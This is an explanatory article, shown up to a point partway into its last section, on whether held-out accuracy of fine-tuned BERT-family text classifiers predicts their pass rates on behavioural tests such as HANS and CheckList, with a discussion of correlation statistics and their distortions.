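# Does test-set accuracy predict how fine-tuned language classifiers do on behavioural tests?

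## Held-out accuracy and behavioural tests

A text classifier assigns one of a fixed set of labels to a piece of text, such as positive or negative for a film review, or duplicate or not for a pair of forum questions. Since about 2018, the standard way to build one has been fine-tuning. Engineers take a language model already trained on a large body of unlabelled text and train it further on labelled examples of the task. They usually measure the result by its accuracy on labelled examples kept out of training. A second measure, borrowed from software engineering, is the behavioural test, a set of inputs that checks one named capability, such as handling negation, with the expected behaviour fixed in advance. The two measures often give different pictures of how good a model is. It is harder to determine whether they also rank models differently.

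### From language model to classifier

Most research on this question uses BERT or a related model. BERT is an encoder, a neural network that turns each word of a text into a list of numbers that depends on the words on both sides of it. In *BERT*, Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) trained it on unlabelled text, mainly by hiding some of the words and adjusting the network until it predicted them well. They also trained it to predict whether one sentence came after another in the source.

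Every input to BERT begins with a special marker, and, as *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains, the numbers at that position after the last layer serve as a summary of the whole text. To make a classifier, one more layer is added, a small "classification head" that converts the summary into one score per label. Training on labelled examples then adjusts the head and the encoder together, which doesn't take long. In *Cost-Aware Model Selection for Text Classification*, Valdes Gonzalez (2026) gave BERT-family models up to four passes over the training data and found that they typically peaked within the first. The head starts from random numbers, so two runs of the same training procedure produce somewhat different classifiers.

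RoBERTa has the same architecture as BERT but was trained more heavily. Liu, Ott and colleagues (2019) concluded in *RoBERTa* that BERT had been trained far too little. Their model learned from 160GB of text, more than ten times as much as BERT, with a new choice of masked words on each pass and no next-sentence prediction, according to *Medical Concept Normalization in a Low-Resource Setting* (2024). *ALBERT* (2019) introduced a smaller version of BERT whose layers share one set of weights. The base version has about 11 million parameters, compared with 109 million for BERT-base, according to *A Comparative Evaluation Of Transformer Models For De-Identification Of Clinical Text Data* (2022), and it learns to detect swapped sentence order instead of predicting the next sentence.

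Newer encoders have achieved higher held-out scores on GLUE, the common benchmark of English-language tasks. *ModernELECTRA* (Shtopko, Stepanov and colleagues, 2026) reports 84.7 for BERT-base, 86.4 for RoBERTa-base and 88.1 for the later DeBERTaV3-base. *UltraBERT* (Park, Lee and Kang, 2026) reached 91.0 this October.

These models are also still in use. Shtopko and colleagues call encoders the workhorse of production language processing, and Park and colleagues list uses in retrieval, quality filtering of the text that larger models train on, and reward modelling for reinforcement learning. *GLiNER Guard* (2026) recommends compact encoders as an always-on first filter for content moderation, with large models handling ambiguous cases. Wikimedia Phabricator's *AI/ML Request*, a ticket from the organisation behind Wikipedia, lists 17 languages in which a BERT-based model can support a feature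 that prompts editors to revise their tone. Much of the appeal is low cost. On four standard datasets, Valdes Gonzalez found fine-tuned encoders competitive with prompted GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and often better, at a tenth to a hundredth of the cost and delay. Stronger chat models have appeared since, but they still generate text token by token to choose between two labels.

### Why the test set shares the training set's quirks

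Dataset builders make a held-out test set by collecting labelled examples from a source and setting some aside. *A Survey on Out-of-Distribution Evaluation of Neural NLP Models* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2023) formally describes the training and test examples as coming from one distribution, P₀. Accuracy on the test examples is therefore in-distribution accuracy. Out-of-distribution data come from a different distribution, such as another kind of text or examples built to break a pattern in the original data. An in-distribution test set can
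 reveal that a model has merely memorised its training examples, but it is much worse at revealing that a model relies on a shortcut that works throughout the source.

Natural language inference (NLI) shows how such habits arise. The task is to decide whether one sentence, the hypothesis, follows from another, the premise. Take the premise "A woman is playing the violin on a crowded platform." The hypothesis "Someone is making music" follows from it (entailment), "The platform is empty" conflicts with it (contradiction), and "The woman is a professional" may or may not be true (neutral). MNLI, the usual dataset for training and testing, has 392,702 training pairs and covers ten genres of text across its training and test sets. Crowd workers wrote the hypotheses. Workers who need a contradiction quickly tend to negate the premise, so words like "no" and "never" become a cue for the label "contradiction".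 A classifier that has learned little besides this cue can also use it to label test examples correctly, because the same kind of worker wrote the test set in the same way.

Adding genres doesn't fix this. Li and colleagues report that even large pre-trained models fine-tuned on MNLI do poorly on another NLI dataset whose sentences come from image captions. *Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) argues more generally that held-out data often contain the same biases as the training data, so accuracy on them can overstate real-world performance.

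### HANS

McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, went looking for one particular family of shortcuts in NLI models. They suspected three rules of thumb, all of which produce the answer "entailment" from the surface of the sentences:

- **Lexical overlap:** answer "entailment" if every word of the hypothesis appears in the premise. This gives the wrong answer for "The doctor was paid by the actor" and "The doctor paid the actor."
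- **Subsequence:** answer "entailment" if the hypothesis is an unbroken stretch of the premise. Wrong for "The doctor near the actor danced" and "The actor danced."
- **Constituent:** answer "entailment" if the hypothesis is a complete grammatical unit of the premise. Wrong for "If the artist slept, the actor ran" and "The artist slept."

Models can easily learn these rules because they usually work, and MNLI has many more pairs that support them than contradict them. HANS (Heuristic Analysis for NLI Systems) has equal numbers of both. For each heuristic, McCoy and colleagues wrote five sentence templates on which the rule gives the right answer and five on which it fails. They generated 1,000 pairs from each template, for a total of 30,000. One subsequence template is "The [noun] [preposition] the [noun] [verb]", which yields "The lawyer by the actor ran" with the hypothesis "The actor ran."

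The HANS vocabulary avoids implausible sentences such as "the book read the student", so a model can't succeed by spotting them. Where a template depends on a verb's grammar, the verb appears at least 50 times in the MNLI training set in each relevant construction. HANS has only two labels, entailment and non-entailment, because the line between "contradiction" and "neutral" is blurry for many of its pairs. A model trained on MNLI still picks from three labels, and both "contradiction" and "neutral" count as non-entailment.

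BERT-base, fine-tuned on MNLI, scored 84.1% on the MNLI test set. On HANS it was nearly always right when the answer was "entailment" and far below chance when it wasn't. When subject and object changed places ("The judge called the lawyer", "The lawyer called the judge") it got 0%. Its better results were 39% on one kind of conjunction and 49% on clauses under "if". Since half of HANS has the answer "entailment", a model that gave that answer every time would score exactly 50% overall, and the non-entailment half is therefore the part to look at. (It is also the part on which fine-tuning runs of the same model vary widely.)

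Difficulty alone probably doesn't explain the models' errors on HANS, because nearly all of them were on the non-entailment half. Workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small paid tasks, were about equally accurate on both halves of a sample, with 75% on entailment and 77% on non-entailment. Their overall accuracy was 76%, against 92% in earlier work on MNLI, though three linguists averaged 97% on HANS. Li and colleagues point out that template-built data change the syntax and style of the text as well as removing the shortcut. Unusual style alone would presumably lower accuracy on the entailment half too, but BERT's accuracy there barely fell.

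### CheckList

HANS covers one task and one family of mistakes. Ribeiro and colleagues designed CheckList to work for any language task and any model, including commercial systems whose internals testers can't inspect. The tester fills in a grid whose rows are capabilities. The suggested starting list has ten: vocabulary and parts of speech, taxonomy (such as synonyms and antonyms), robustness to typos and irrelevant changes, named entities, fairness, order of events in time, negation, coreference (who "he" or "she" is), semantic roles (who did what to whom), and logic. The columns are three types of test, each with its own rule for passing.

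A **minimum functionality test (MFT)** consists of simple cases with known labels. The model passes a case if it gives an acceptable label. For example, the acceptable labels for "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't" are positive and neutral. The research models in the study had only "positive" and "negative" labels, so a probability of "positive" between 1/3 and 2/3 counted as neutral.

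An **invariance test (INV)** makes an edit that shouldn't change the model's prediction, such as changing "Cuba" to "Canada" in a tweet to an airline about where it should fly. The model fails only if its predicted label changes and its probability moves by more than 0.1, so a small shift across the decision boundary doesn't count as a failure.

A **directional test (DIR)** makes an edit that should push the prediction one way. If the tester adds "You are lame." to the end of a tweet, the sentiment shouldn't become more positive, and the model fails if its score rises by more than 0.1. For an added compliment the rule runs in reverse. The score doesn't have to move in the right direction; it only has to avoid moving much in the wrong one. (Some directional tests on other tasks do demand a particular label after the edit.)

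The pass rate is the share of cases that pass, and the paper reports its complement, the failure rate. A classifier that answered "positive" with 90% confidence to every input would pass every invariance test and both of those directional tests, and only the MFTs would expose it. Averaging pass rates over the three test types therefore combines rather different achievements.

Testers can generate many test cases from a template. "I {NEGATION} {POS_VERB} the {THING}" has three slots, each with a list of fillers ("didn't", "can't say I"; "love", "like"; "food", "flight", "service"), and the software produces every combination. RoBERTa can suggest more fillers. For "I really ___ the flight", it suggests "enjoyed", "liked", "loved" and "regret", which the tester sorts into positive and negative lists. Invariance and directional tests can also use real text without labels, because they compare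 the model's output before and after an edit. For sentiment, Ribeiro and colleagues used airline tweets.

They tested BERT-base and RoBERTa-base, fine-tuned on a set of film-review sentences called SST-2, alongside the paid sentiment services that Microsoft, Google and Amazon offered in November 2019. Held-out accuracy on SST-2 was 92.7% for BERT and 94.8% for RoBERTa. Some of the failure rates, in per cent:

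| Sentiment test | Type | BERT | RoBERTa | Microsoft | Google | Amazon |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plainly positive or negative adjectives | MFT | 0.0 | 0.2 | 4.0 | 15.0 | 2.8 |
| Neutral adjectives and nouns | MFT | 94.6 | 81.8 | 0.0 | 7.6 | 4.8 |
| Opinion has changed over time | MFT | 18.8 | 11.0 | 41.0 | 36.6 | 42.2 |
| "The food is not poor" | MFT | 13.2 | 2.6 | 18.8 | 54.2 | 29.4 |
| Negation at the end of the sentence | MFT | 84.8 | 7.2 | 100.0 | 90.4 | 100.0 |
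| Question with the answer "No" | MFT | 55.4 | 54.8 | 96.8 | 90.8 | 81.6 |
| Swap two neighbouring letters | INV | 5.2 | 3.8 | 5.6 | 10.2 | 10.4 |
| Change a place name | INV | 7.6 | 6.4 | 7.0 | 20.8 | 14.8 |
| Add a negative phrase | DIR | 0.0 | 13.2 | 0.8 | 34.6 | 5.0 |

The published tests are a selection with high failure rates, so they don't show how often the models fail in general. The second row is weak evidence about BERT and RoBERTa, because neither had seen the label "neutral" in training. These two research models did better than the commercial ones on almost all the tests that don't depend on "neutral", despite having been trained on film reviews.

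The negation failures are harder to attribute to gaps in the held-out data, since about 18% of the SST-2 validation sentences contain a negation. BERT classified 91.5% of those sentences correctly, and RoBERTa 93.9%. Yet in the behavioural tests, BERT failed 84.8% of the cases with the negation at the end. When neutral words separated the negation from a positive word, BERT failed 74.0% of the cases and RoBERTa 30.2%. Accuracy on held-out sentences that contain a negation is therefore a poor substitute for testing how a model handles negation.

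On a second task, spotting duplicate questions from Quora, the models' accuracies were closer still, at 91.1% for BERT and 91.3% for RoBERTa, both above the human score on that benchmark. Ribeiro and colleagues found that BERT failed 98.0% of the cases in which two questions differ only in "before" and "after", and RoBERTa failed 34.4%. BERT failed 61.8% of the cases that required telling questions like "Is Jordan Perry an advisor?" from "Did Jordan Perry use to be an advisor?", and RoBERTa failed 96.8%. When a switch to the passive reversed who did what to whom, as in "Does Danielle support Alyssa?" and "Is Danielle supported by Alyssa?", BERT labelled the questions as duplicates 97.4% of the time and RoBERTa always did.

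Ribeiro and colleagues also ran two user studies to see whether CheckList helps people test models. In the first, the team behind Microsoft's sentiment service used it for about five hours. The service was a mature product with in-house benchmarks, some of them on negation. The team thought of roughly 30 tests, had time to implement about 20, and found many bugs it hadn't known about. It also had ideas that were new to the researchers, such as testing sentiment inside hashtags ("#IHateYou"). The study had no comparison group, so it amounts to a testimonial, though a fairly good one.

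The second study compared three groups of six people, all with at least a graduate course's worth of experience in language processing. Each person had two hours to test BERT on the Quora task, writing only MFTs. Those without guidance wrote 5.8 tests on average and found 2.2 bugs that they rated as worth fixing or more serious. Those given a list of capabilities wrote 10.2 tests and found 5.5 such bugs, and those given the list and the template tools wrote 13.5 and found 6.2. Most of the gain in bugs came from the list, while the templates mainly increased the number of cases per test, from about 5 to 198. The groups were very small, though a new rater who reassessed the bugs arrived at nearly the same totals. The contents of a test suite depend heavily on who wrote it and with what help, which makes it harder to compare models by pass rate.

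### The question of prediction

HANS and CheckList establish that held-out accuracy can greatly overstate a model's ability, but they leave open whether more accurate models also do better on behavioural tests. Accuracy could overrate every model and still rank them correctly, in which case choosing the most accurate model would also be a sound way to choose the one that does best on behavioural tests.

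Comparing BERT and RoBERTa can't show whether test-set accuracy predicts behavioural test results, because any two models' scores fit a straight line. On sentiment, RoBERTa is 2.1 points more accurate than BERT and much better at negation, but worse when someone adds an insult to a tweet. On the Quora questions, the two models are 0.2 points apart in accuracy, and which one does better varies from one behavioural test to the next.

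Answering the question therefore requires more models, and both the set of models and the behavioural test must be specified. The question is then whether, among models fine-tuned for the same task, those with higher in-distribution accuracy also have higher pass rates on the test. The set could be BERT, RoBERTa and ALBERT in several sizes, one model fine-tuned a hundred times with different random seeds, or copies of a single model saved at different points in training. There is no reason to expect the same answer for all three sets.

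## How the correlation is computed and what distorts it

Studies of this question usually plot each classifier as a point, with its in-distribution accuracy on the horizontal axis and its behavioural-test pass rate on the vertical axis. They then summarise the relationship with a correlation coefficient, a number between −1 and 1. The coefficient depends on which classifiers and behavioural test are chosen, how widely the accuracies are spread, and how noisy the scores are.

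### What counts as a point

A correlation across architectures is useful to someone choosing among published models. A correlation across random seeds is useful to someone who has fine-tuned BERT twenty times and is deciding whether to keep the most accurate copy. If the points are checkpoints from a single run, the correlation can help decide when to stop training, and if they are models trained on different datasets, it can help decide which data to collect.

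Researchers have chosen very different points. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, trained more than 3,000 models, mostly image classifiers, that differed in architecture, seed, amount of training data and much else, and they plotted each model separately instead of averaging over seeds. Zhou, Nie and colleagues (2020), in *The Curse of Performance Instability in Analysis Datasets*, used checkpoints of NLI models. They computed a rank correlation across the checkpoints of one run, did the same for every seed, and took the mean:

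Corr(i, j) = (1/|S|) · Σₛ Spearman(scores on dataset i, scores on dataset j, over the checkpoints of seed s)

where S is the set of seeds. Computing the correlation within each seed keeps differences between runs from getting mixed up with changes during a run.

Such mixing can change the answer completely. The table shows made-up scores, in per cent, for three fine-tuning runs each of a small model and a large one.

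| Classifier | Accuracy | Pass rate, test A | Pass rate, test B | Pass rate, test C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small, run 1 | 83 | 30 | 46 | 67 |
| Small, run 2 | 84 | 27 | 52 | 70 |
| Small, run 3 | 85 | 30 | 58 | 73 |
| Large, run 1 | 87 | 60 | 42 | 37 |
| Large, run 2 | 88 | 57 | 48 | 40 |
| Large, run 3 | 89 | 60 | 54 | 43 |
| *Correlation within each size* | | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| *Correlation over all six* | | 0.92 | 0 | −0.85 |

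On test A, accuracy doesn't help in choosing among runs of the same size. The pooled correlation is 0.92 only because the large model does better on both accuracy and the test. On test B, accuracy ranks the runs of each size perfectly, but pooling the sizes hides this. On test C, pooling reverses the relationship found within each size. The pooled figures are relevant for choosing between the small and large models, and are misleading only when used to choose among runs of the same size.

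This happens with real models too. On a dataset of wildlife photos, Miller and colleagues found that models pretrained on a large general image collection followed one line and models trained from scratch followed another. When they fitted the groups separately, R², the share of the variance that the line explains, was 0.88 for the first and 0.54 for the second. For a line with one predictor, R² is the square of the correlation, so the correlations were about 0.94 and 0.73. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) compared robustness to corrupted images with robustness to drawings and other renditions of objects. The correlation was 0.35 over all the models compared but 0.76 within one category of specially trained models.

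A partial correlation, which removes the influence of a third variable such as model size, is sometimes a reasonable compromise. In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026), removing the effect of size lowered the average correlation among a benchmark's subtasks from 0.64 to 0.48.

### Pearson, Spearman and Kendall

Pearson's r measures how closely the points follow a straight line:

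r = Σ(xᵢ − x̄)(yᵢ − ȳ) / √[Σ(xᵢ − x̄)² · Σ(yᵢ − ȳ)²]

Here x is accuracy, y is the pass rate and bars mark averages. The numerator is positive when classifiers with above-average accuracy tend to have above-average pass rates, and the denominator keeps the result between −1 and 1.

Spearman's ρ is Pearson's r computed on ranks. It measures whether more accurate classifiers generally pass more cases, regardless of whether the points form a line. Without ties it simplifies to

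ρ = 1 − 6Σdᵢ² / [n(n² − 1)]

where d is the gap between a classifier's two ranks and n is the number of classifiers.

Kendall's τ goes through the classifiers pair by pair:

τ = (C − D) / [n(n − 1)/2]

C is the number of pairs in which the more accurate classifier also has the higher pass rate, and D is the number in which it has the lower pass rate. Kendall's τ has the most practical interpretation of the three coefficients. If τ is 0.6 and there are no ties, the more accurate classifier has the higher pass rate in 80% of pairs.

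The coefficients can differ widely. Suppose five classifiers have accuracies of 60, 84, 85, 86 and 87 and pass rates of 10, 53, 52, 51 and 50. Then r is 0.99, ρ is 0 and τ is −0.2. The weakest classifier produces almost all of r, while among the four accurate enough to use, higher accuracy always goes with a lower pass rate. The rank coefficients can also be higher than r. Accuracies of 82, 83, 84, 85 and 86 with pass rates of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 90 give a ρ and τ of 1 but an r of only 0.73, because pass rate always rises with accuracy but is far from a straight line.

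Even on well-behaved data, the three coefficients are not interchangeable. Perlitz, Gera and colleagues compared more than 40 benchmarks in *Do These LLM Benchmarks Agree?* (2024) and found that τ was typically about 0.2 lower than r for the same pair, so a τ of 0.6 and an r of 0.8 may well describe the same data. They also found researchers declaring "high" agreement at cut-offs of 0.7 or 0.8, in one case using the same cut-off for both kinds of coefficient.

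Rank coefficients are also sensitive to near-ties, because they count a 0.1-point difference as much as a 10-point one. *STRABLE* (2026) derives how well two independent benchmarks of equal size should agree on a ranking. Their disagreement shrinks exponentially as the benchmarks grow, at a rate set by the two models that are hardest to tell apart.

### Logit and probit scales

Accuracy can't go above 100%, but a straight line fitted to accuracies can predict values that do. Equal gains in percentage points also remove different shares of the errors. Going from 50% to 55% removes a tenth of them, while going from 90% to 95% removes half. The logit, ln(p/(1 − p)), accounts for this by stretching the ends of the scale, so the two improvements become 0.20 and 0.75. The probit does nearly the same with the bell curve: 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 97.7% becomes 2. Neither changes the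 order of the classifiers, so the choice of scale affects r and fitted lines but not ρ or τ. *An Anchored Logistic Family for Bounded Trait Measurement and Growth* (2026) points out that ρ and τ stay the same under any increasing transformation.

On image data the improvement is real but modest. *The Evolution of Out-of-Distribution Robustness Throughout Fine-Tuning* (2021) reports that R² rose from about 0.98 on the ordinary scale to over 0.99 on the probit scale for two standard datasets, and the logit did slightly better still. Miller and colleagues offer a simple theory of why it works. Imagine two bell-shaped clouds of data, one per label, and classifiers that draw a straight boundary between them. If the new data multiply the distance between the clouds by α and their width by γ, then

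probit(new accuracy) ≈ (α/γ) × probit(old accuracy)

as long as any other shift of the clouds has a direction unrelated to the classifiers. The relation can break down when an adversary picks that direction knowing the classifiers' weaknesses, and a behavioural test such as HANS, built around shortcuts that its makers expected models to use, is uncomfortably close to that case.

There are other reasons not to expect a straight line. *Accuracy on the Curve* (2023) found that the relation was linear on probit axes for datasets without spurious correlations but stayed curved for datasets with them. *Why do classifier accuracies show linear trends under distribution shift?* (2020) found that two straight segments on the ordinary scale fitted the results for 66 image models as well as one line on the probit scale. A good fit on probit axes is therefore weak evidence for any particular explanation.

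Neither scale can represent a score of 0% or 100%. BERT scored 0% on the HANS pairs that swap subject and object, and 100% on CheckList's plainly positive or negative adjectives. The usual fix is to add 0.5 to the number of passes and 0.5 to the number of failures. A score of 0 out of 100 then becomes a logit of −5.3, and 0 out of 1,000 becomes −7.6. Because the position of an extreme point depends on how many cases the tester generated, rank coefficients are safer for such tests.

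### Effective robustness

Once there is a line, it is possible to measure how far a classifier lies above or below it. Taori and colleagues call this vertical distance effective robustness:

effective robustness = acc₂ − β(acc₁)

acc₁ is accuracy on the standard test set, acc₂ is accuracy on the shifted data, and β(acc₁) is the value of acc₂ that the line predicts. They fitted the line on the logit scale, using only models without special robustness training or extra data. For a behavioural test, the pass rate takes the place of acc₂.

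For example, suppose the line is logit(pass rate) = 2 × logit(accuracy) − 3. It predicts a pass rate of 58% for a classifier with 84% accuracy and 73% for one with 88%. If their actual pass rates are 65% and 70%, their effective robustness is +7 and −3 points. The more accurate classifier still passes more cases, but fewer than the line predicts.

A classifier with positive effective robustness is not necessarily the better choice. Taori and colleagues found that models trained to resist deliberately misleading images had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points on one set of video frames. Yet on the same set, robustness training lowered the accuracy of one widely used architecture by an average of 8.5 points. The models did better on the frames than their standard test accuracy predicted, but that standard accuracy was low. Taori and colleagues therefore also report "relative robustness",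 the amount by which a technique changes a model's accuracy on the shifted data.

Liu, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Are Sample-Efficient NLP Models More Robust?*, measured the same quantity in language models differently. They fine-tuned each kind of model on training subsets of various sizes and interpolated between the results to compare two kinds at equal in-distribution accuracy. This method needs many more training runs but doesn't require one line to fit every model.

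### Range restriction

A correlation shrinks when the classifiers in the plot have similar accuracies, even if the underlying relation is unchanged. Suppose accuracy and pass rate correlate at 0.8 over a broad set of classifiers, and express both in standard deviations. A classifier that is one standard deviation above average in accuracy is then 0.8 above average in pass rate, give or take a scatter of 0.6 (because 0.8² + 0.6² = 1). Now keep only classifiers whose accuracies have a fifth of the original spread. Accuracy now accounts for a spread of only 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16 in the pass rates, while the scatter is still 0.6. The correlation becomes

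0.16 / √(0.16² + 0.6²) ≈ 0.26

Psychologists know this problem from admission tests, because a university only sees the later grades of the applicants it admits. Pfaffel, Kollmayer and colleagues (2016), in *A Missing Data Approach to Correct for Direct and Indirect Range Restrictions*, give the standard correction, due to the psychologist Robert Thorndike:

r_full = (S/s) · r / √[1 + r²(S²/s² − 1)]

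where r is the correlation in the narrow group, s is the standard deviation of the predictor in that group and S is its standard deviation in the full group. With r = 0.26 and S/s = 5 it gives back 0.8. Switching to ranks doesn't avoid the problem. *Beyond Correlation* (2024), a study of measures of audio quality, divided its data into halves and quarters by quality and found that both Pearson's and Spearman's coefficients shifted considerably.

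The correction assumes that the relation is a straight line, that the scatter around it is the same everywhere, and that the narrow group was selected from the full group on the predictor. The last assumption is a serious problem for fine-tuned classifiers. Twenty runs of BERT differ from one another in their random seeds, whereas RoBERTa differs from BERT in its pre-training, so the runs are not a subset of the population of architectures. There is no reason to expect half a point of accuracy from a lucky seed to bring the same gain on HANS as half a point from better pre-training. Applying the formula to the runs would assume that the gains are the same, which is what a researcher wants to find out.

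Selection can also create a correlation between unrelated scores. Zimmermann, Klusmann and Hampe (2017), in *Correcting the predictive validity of a selection test*, simulated 1,000 applicants with two unrelated scores and admitted the 20% with the highest sum. Among those admitted, the scores correlated at −0.71, because applicants with a low score on one needed a high score on the other to get in. Published classifiers could show a similar effect if people tend to publish models that are either unusually accurate or unusually robust.

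### Measurement error

Noise in either score also pulls a correlation towards zero. The reliability of a score, R, is the share of its variance that reflects real differences between the classifiers. The attenuation formula is

r_observed = r_true × √(R_accuracy × R_pass rate)

If the true correlation is 0.8, and reliability is 0.95 for accuracy and 0.5 for the pass rate, the observed correlation will be around 0.55.

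Some of the noise comes from the choice of test questions. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives the standard error of an accuracy p on n independent questions as √[p(1 − p)/n], which is 0.37 points for an accuracy of 84% on 10,000 questions. This hardly matters for architectures several points apart, but it can account for much of the spread among runs of one model that differ by a few tenths of a point. Because all the runs answer the same questions, they share part of this error, and the shared part cancels when they are compared. If two classifiers' scores on individual questions correlate at 0.5, the standard error of the difference between their accuracies is 0.37 points, compared with 0.52 if the scores were uncorrelated.

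Results also vary with the random seed used in training. This variation is the subject of study in a plot of fine-tuning runs, but it is noise in a plot of architectures, where one run per architecture may give a very unreliable pass rate. Averaging over several runs reduces this noise. If the pass rate from a single run has a reliability of 0.5, the mean of five runs has a reliability of 5 × 0.5/(1 + 4 × 0.5) = 0.83, and the observed correlation in the example above would rise from 0.55 to about 0.71.

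A researcher can estimate reliability by splitting the measurements into two random halves and correlating the halves. *The Illusion of Robustness* (2026) does this for the effect of irrelevant context on chat models' answers, and uses the result to interpret near-zero correlations between models. On one benchmark, noise would have reduced a true correlation by at most 25%, so a true correlation of 0.30 would still have appeared as 0.22 or more, and noise alone couldn't explain the near-zero values. The same check would be useful for behavioural tests, but all cases from a template should go in the same half because they tend to fail together.

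Dividing an observed correlation by √(R_accuracy × R_pass rate) recovers the true correlation in principle, but the reliabilities are themselves estimates, and a small error in a low one can change the result a lot. Corrected values can also exceed 1, in which case *Tracing Psychometric Inference in Large Language Models* (2026) caps them at 1. *Measured or Real?* (2026) recommends the more cautious approach of checking that both reliabilities are clearly above zero, then using the upper ends of their confidence intervals in the formula. For an observed correlation of 0.40, reliabilities of 0.9 and 0.3 give a corrected value of 0.77, while upper limits of 0.95 and 0.6 give 0.53.

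### Few points

The Fisher interval shows how little a handful of classifiers can establish. It starts by transforming r:

z = ½ ln[(1 + r)/(1 − r)]

The transformed value has a standard error of about 1/√(n − 3). A 95% interval runs from z − 1.96/√(n − 3) to z + 1.96/√(n − 3), and the inverse function, tanh, converts both ends back into correlations. For an observed r of 0.6:

| Number of classifiers | 95% interval |
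|---|---|
| 5 | −0.60 to 0.97 |
| 7 | −0.28 to 0.93 |
| 10 | −0.05 to 0.89 |
| 30 | 0.31 to 0.79 |
| 100 | 0.46 to 0.71 |

One study of depression classifiers had only seven points. With that many, an r of 0.6 is compatible with anything from a mildly negative relation to a nearly perfect one. The formula for this interval also assumes that the points are independent and roughly normally distributed. It would give far too narrow an interval for a hundred checkpoints from one run, because each differs only slightly from the one before and together they carry much less information than a hundred separate runs.

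Perlitz and colleagues found similar instability in practice. With few models, the standard deviation of τ between random subsets approached 0.25. Agreement between one pair of chat-model benchmarks ranged from about 0.65 to 0.99, depending on how many models were compared.

### Ceilings, floors and averages

A test that every classifier passes, or every classifier fails, can't correlate with anything. BERT and RoBERTa both failed at least 97% of CheckList's question pairs in which a switch to the passive reversed the roles, so there was almost no difference between their scores for accuracy to predict. Benchmark scores can also be too close together. *FrontierMat* (2026) mentions two models that scored 94.8% and 94.9% on an older materials-science benchmark but differed by 18.7 points on FrontierMat's harder problems.

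A floor effect, where some models score near the bottom of the scale, can also distort the correlation. ImageNet-A consists of images that one model, ResNet-50, got wrong. Taori and colleagues found that models less accurate than ResNet-50 scored close to chance on it, while scores rose steeply with accuracy among more accurate models. How much accuracy seemed to matter would therefore have depended on whether a researcher tested the weaker models, the stronger ones or both.

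Averaging many behavioural tests into one score reduces noise but changes what the correlation measures. Suppose each of ten tests correlates at 0.3 with accuracy and at 0.2 with each of the others, and all have the same spread. Their average correlates with accuracy at 0.57, because much of the variation specific to each test cancels out. Accuracy then seems to predict behaviour fairly well, even though it remains a poor predictor of performance on negation or any other single capability in the suite. If the spreads differ, the tests with the widest spread dominate the average. When pass rates vary by 20 points on one test and 2 on another, the average depends almost entirely on the first.

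Averaging over test sets can also hide opposite trends. Liu, Kumar and colleagues found that larger BERT models had better effective robustness on sentiment analysis, on average across out-of-distribution test sets. But larger models had worse effective robustness when trained on the short sentences of SST-2 and tested on full-length film reviews.

### What a study should report

The most useful thing to publish is the scatter plot, with each point's architecture and run marked, because it often makes outliers, floors and separate lines obvious. It should be accompanied by the number of classifiers, how the researcher chose them and the standard deviation of their accuracies. Perlitz and colleagues recommend using at least ten models, sampled at random from the whole available range. They also recommend separate correlations for groups of 5, 10 and 20 neighbours in the ranking, because two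 benchmarks' rankings are often similar across the whole field but different among the top few models. Given the Fisher intervals, ten models is a low minimum. *One Capability or Many?* (2026) kept only benchmarks that shared more than a hundred models with every other, to hold the standard error of each correlation below about 0.1. Most studies can't include that many architectures, but a hundred fine-tuning runs of a small encoder are feasible.

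Each score also needs an error bar. Miller asks researchers to report the number of questions and, where questions come in related groups, the number of groups and a standard error that accounts for the grouping. In one case this correction tripled the standard error. For a behavioural test the natural group is the template, and HANS has 30,000 pairs but only 30 templates. Published error bars already tend to be too small, by 40 to 60% in typical evaluations of language models, according to work by Messing summarised in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026).

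A correlation also needs something to compare it with. Perlitz and colleagues suggest judging a benchmark's agreement with a reference against the agreement that other benchmarks achieve, rather than against a fixed cut-off. For general-purpose models, Epoch AI's *benchmark correlations* page gives a median ρ of 0.73 across 17 benchmarks, with 0.79 within a subject category and 0.68 between categories. Those models differ enormously in overall ability, so the figures would be an unfair standard for twenty runs of BERT. A better baseline for the correlation between MNLI accuracy and HANS would be the correlation between MNLI and another ordinary NLI test set over the same classifiers.

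Finally, the researcher should check whether the result depends on a few cases. *RehearsalBench* (2026), which tests models' predictions about changes in companies, compares the ranking of 12 models on the benchmark with their ranking on real changes. It reports a ρ of 0.92, with p = 0.0002 from a permutation test that shuffled one set of scores 10,000 times. It also reports that ρ falls to 0.73 without two changes at US banks. For a behavioural test, the equivalent check is to drop one template at a time and recompute the correlation.

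## Depression classifiers: one strong correlation and one near zero

*DECK* (Novikova and Shkaruta, 2022) ran 23 behavioural tests on seven fine-tuned classifiers that label a text "depressed" or "non-depressed". The models' in-distribution accuracy correlated strongly with their pass rates on minimum functionality tests (r = 0.723) but hardly at all with their pass rates on directional tests (r = 0.016). Judging by the appendix, which gives every model's score on every test, much of this contrast seems to come from how the tests work and from a single weak model. It therefore may not mean that accuracy predicts simple behaviour but not sensitivity to symptoms.

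The setting is typical of the field. *Large Language Models for Mental Health Prediction* (Bleuze, Fort and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 201 studies published between 2019 and 2024. About three-quarters dealt with depressive disorders, and two-thirds used posts from social media or forums. BERT appeared in 61.7% of the studies, RoBERTa in 24.4% and ALBERT in 7.5%. To the reviewers' knowledge, none of the systems was in routine clinical use.

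### Models and data

Novikova and Shkaruta fine-tuned the base versions of BERT, RoBERTa and ALBERT on three English datasets:

- **Self-diagnosis tweets (TWSelfDiag):** 23,454 tweets, about half of them from users who had tweeted that they had a diagnosis of depression. All of such a user's tweets from the month before that announcement count as "depressed", whatever their subject. The test set has 2,476 tweets.
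- **Health tweets (TWPhmDepr):** 273 tweets with the label "depressed" and 273 about Alzheimer's disease, cancer, heart attacks, Parkinson's disease and strokes. The test set has 57 tweets.
- **Clinical interviews (DAIC-WoZ):** transcripts of 189 interviews, cut into single utterances. The labels depend on the interviewee's score on the PHQ-8, a standard questionnaire about eight symptoms of depression. The test set has 6,697 utterances, 30% of them "depressed".

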